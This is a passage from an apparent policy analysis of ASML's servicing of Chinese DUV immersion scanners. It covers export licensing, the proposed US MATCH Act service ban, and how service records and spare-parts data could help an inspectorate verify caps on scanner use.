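Fedasiuk and Torres write that China's immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. If ASML visited each of the 343 scanners twice a year, it would make almost 700 visits annually. Those visits would give an inspectorate a very good source of dated readings.

The claim rests on one person's estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres took it from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article attributes it to an unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, who may have had a particular model or an unusually busy fab in mind.

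CNAS adds that only ASML can provide this maintenance and that cutting it off would significantly degrade the fleet in just a year. It gives no failure rates and does not estimate how much output would fall. Independent engineers have reportedly upgraded DUV scanners in Chinese fabs, which suggests that ASML is not the only possible provider, at least for some jobs.

Even if the six-month figure is right, its value to an inspectorate depends on why the machines need the visits. If visits happen at fixed intervals, as some maintenance does, inspectors could not tell from the number of visits how much a machine had run, but the engineer could still read the pulse counter and note the laser's condition each time.

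Alternatively, a visit may be due after a certain amount of use, which a busy machine reaches in six months. For a scanner that runs 7,400 hours a year, that would mean a visit every 3,700 hours. A scanner that ran 2,000 hours a year would then need a visit every 22 months, and one that secretly ran 4,000 would need one every 11. Across a few hundred machines, that difference would be easy to see. CNAS does not specify which kind of maintenance the expert meant, but ASML could presumably settle the question from its service schedules.

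### The Dutch licences

US citizens and companies need a licence to service controlled lithography machines at fabs that make advanced chips, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets Washington control some foreign goods that rely on American technology, but it does not explicitly cover service after a sale. ASML therefore continued to service its DUV machines in China.

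The Netherlands tightened its own controls in 2024. That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would restrict work on ASML's best immersion scanners. ASML's licences to maintain them and supply spare parts would allegedly expire at the end of the year. The United States had reportedly threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop servicing voluntarily.

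In September 2024, the Dutch government added two more types of chipmaking machine to its national control list. ASML then needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for machines of those types it had already sold to Chinese customers, as Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions* describes.

In December 2025, CNAS described ASML as still actively maintaining machines in China. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that the rules allow basic maintenance.

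Export licensing could help an inspectorate. A government that has to approve exports of spare parts could require ASML to report every shipment, with serial numbers, and would then hold a record outside the host's control. But one licence may cover many shipments, so the existing licence files may show only what ASML had permission to send. They would also omit parts that ASML supplied from a workshop inside China.

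### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would replace this patchwork with something close to a ban. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a companion bill followed in the Senate on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, US agencies would list the equipment and fabs covered by the bill within 60 days of it becoming law. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would extend American rules to any foreign-made machine containing American software, technology or components.

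The bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the limits would apply to any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and to the companies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It calls the servicing clause the critical part of the effort to align allies' controls.

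As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act had not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Quell expects Congress to take up in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the companion bill, backed adding a group of measures on advanced chip sales to China to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the MATCH Act is one of them.

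Dutch politicians were still trying to stop it that week. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December that the lower house of parliament had decided to write to Congress, an unusual step. A day later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

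### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters of a service ban argue that stopping new sales does little about the machines China already has. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the fleet could keep running indefinitely with continued servicing. They would base the ban on what a machine can do instead of who owns it, so that a chipmaker could not avoid it by using a fab that is not on an American list.

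The usual objection to a ban is that it would push China to build its own scanners sooner. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued this in October 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and will continue regardless. It adds that China has few experienced lithography engineers, so a ban would force it to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones.

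The near-term numbers favour the supporters. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reports that China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025 and that its domestic programme aims to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At 20 a year, replacing 343 immersion scanners would take about 17 years. Production could grow, though, and a ban would give Chinese fabs a strong reason to accept worse machines in the meantime.

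Dassen's warning may be right, but one would expect ASML to make it, given the sales at stake. China should account for about 20% of the company's sales in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

The Dutch government objects mainly to how the bill would work. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In June he had also warned that limits on servicing delivered machines could affect Dutch national security and Dutch companies' market position (Tom's Hardware, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic,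 similarly argued in November that allies should agree on controls together (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

In their published arguments, CNAS and AEI treat servicing as a way to keep machines productive, while ASML and the Dutch ministers talk about sales, competition and sovereignty. None of them counts the loss of information as a drawback of a ban. ASML came closest when it argued in the June 2026 dispute that it would know if someone were running a smuggled EUV machine, but it did not offer this as a reason to keep servicing DUV machines in China.

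### What an inspectorate would lose

A service ban would end ASML's visits, parts deliveries and pulse readings at the fabs it covered. The host would turn to independent engineers, stored parts and local copies. The service records would then be in the host's country, and nobody outside would know how long the new parts last. If a local laser chamber lasted half as long as Cymer's, it would need replacing twice as often, and an honest host could appear to have run its machine twice as much as it declared.

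A genuine part found in a banned fab would show that someone had broken the ban, but not how long the scanner had run. If the ban covered only some fabs, inspectors might learn more from the others, because a fab that received far more ASML parts than its own scanners' running hours explained could be passing some on to banned fabs.

Losing this evidence matters only if there is a limit on scanner use to check. Without a limit, a host can run its scanners as much as it likes, however good the records are. A service ban, by contrast, would reduce output whenever it idled a machine.

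If China's 343 immersion scanners could each run for 7,400 hours a year, as a well-maintained EUV scanner can, the fleet could run for about 2.5 million hours a year. Suppose an agreement capped each scanner at 2,000 hours a year, and service records and parts accounts would reveal any use above 1.5 times the cap. China could then use at most about 1 million hours a year without being caught. A service ban without an agreement would have to remove roughly 60% of the fleet's capacity to limit use as much.

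A ban might achieve that. Iran lost the use of most of its F-14s without American support, but Russian airlines coped much better. The 60% figure also depends on evidence from spare parts working about as well for DUV machines as the earlier calculation suggests.

If a ban began several years before an agreement, the inspectorate would start without a reliable baseline, much as the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge parts after its monitoring stopped. The host would also have developed its own repair engineers and parts suppliers, and would still have them when ASML returned. Before a ban began, ASML could at least record each laser's pulse total and the serial numbers and condition of its main parts.

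The Netherlands could also license spare parts and service visits only for scanners whose owners let ASML report pulse totals and replaced parts to an inspectorate. Owners who refused would lose service, so the threat of a ban would give owners a reason to cooperate with inspections.

China might reject such a condition if it came from a foreign government. In April 2026, its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online. A reporting duty in a treaty China had signed would be easier to defend. China would also have a practical reason to accept it, since its fabs would get dependable service in return.
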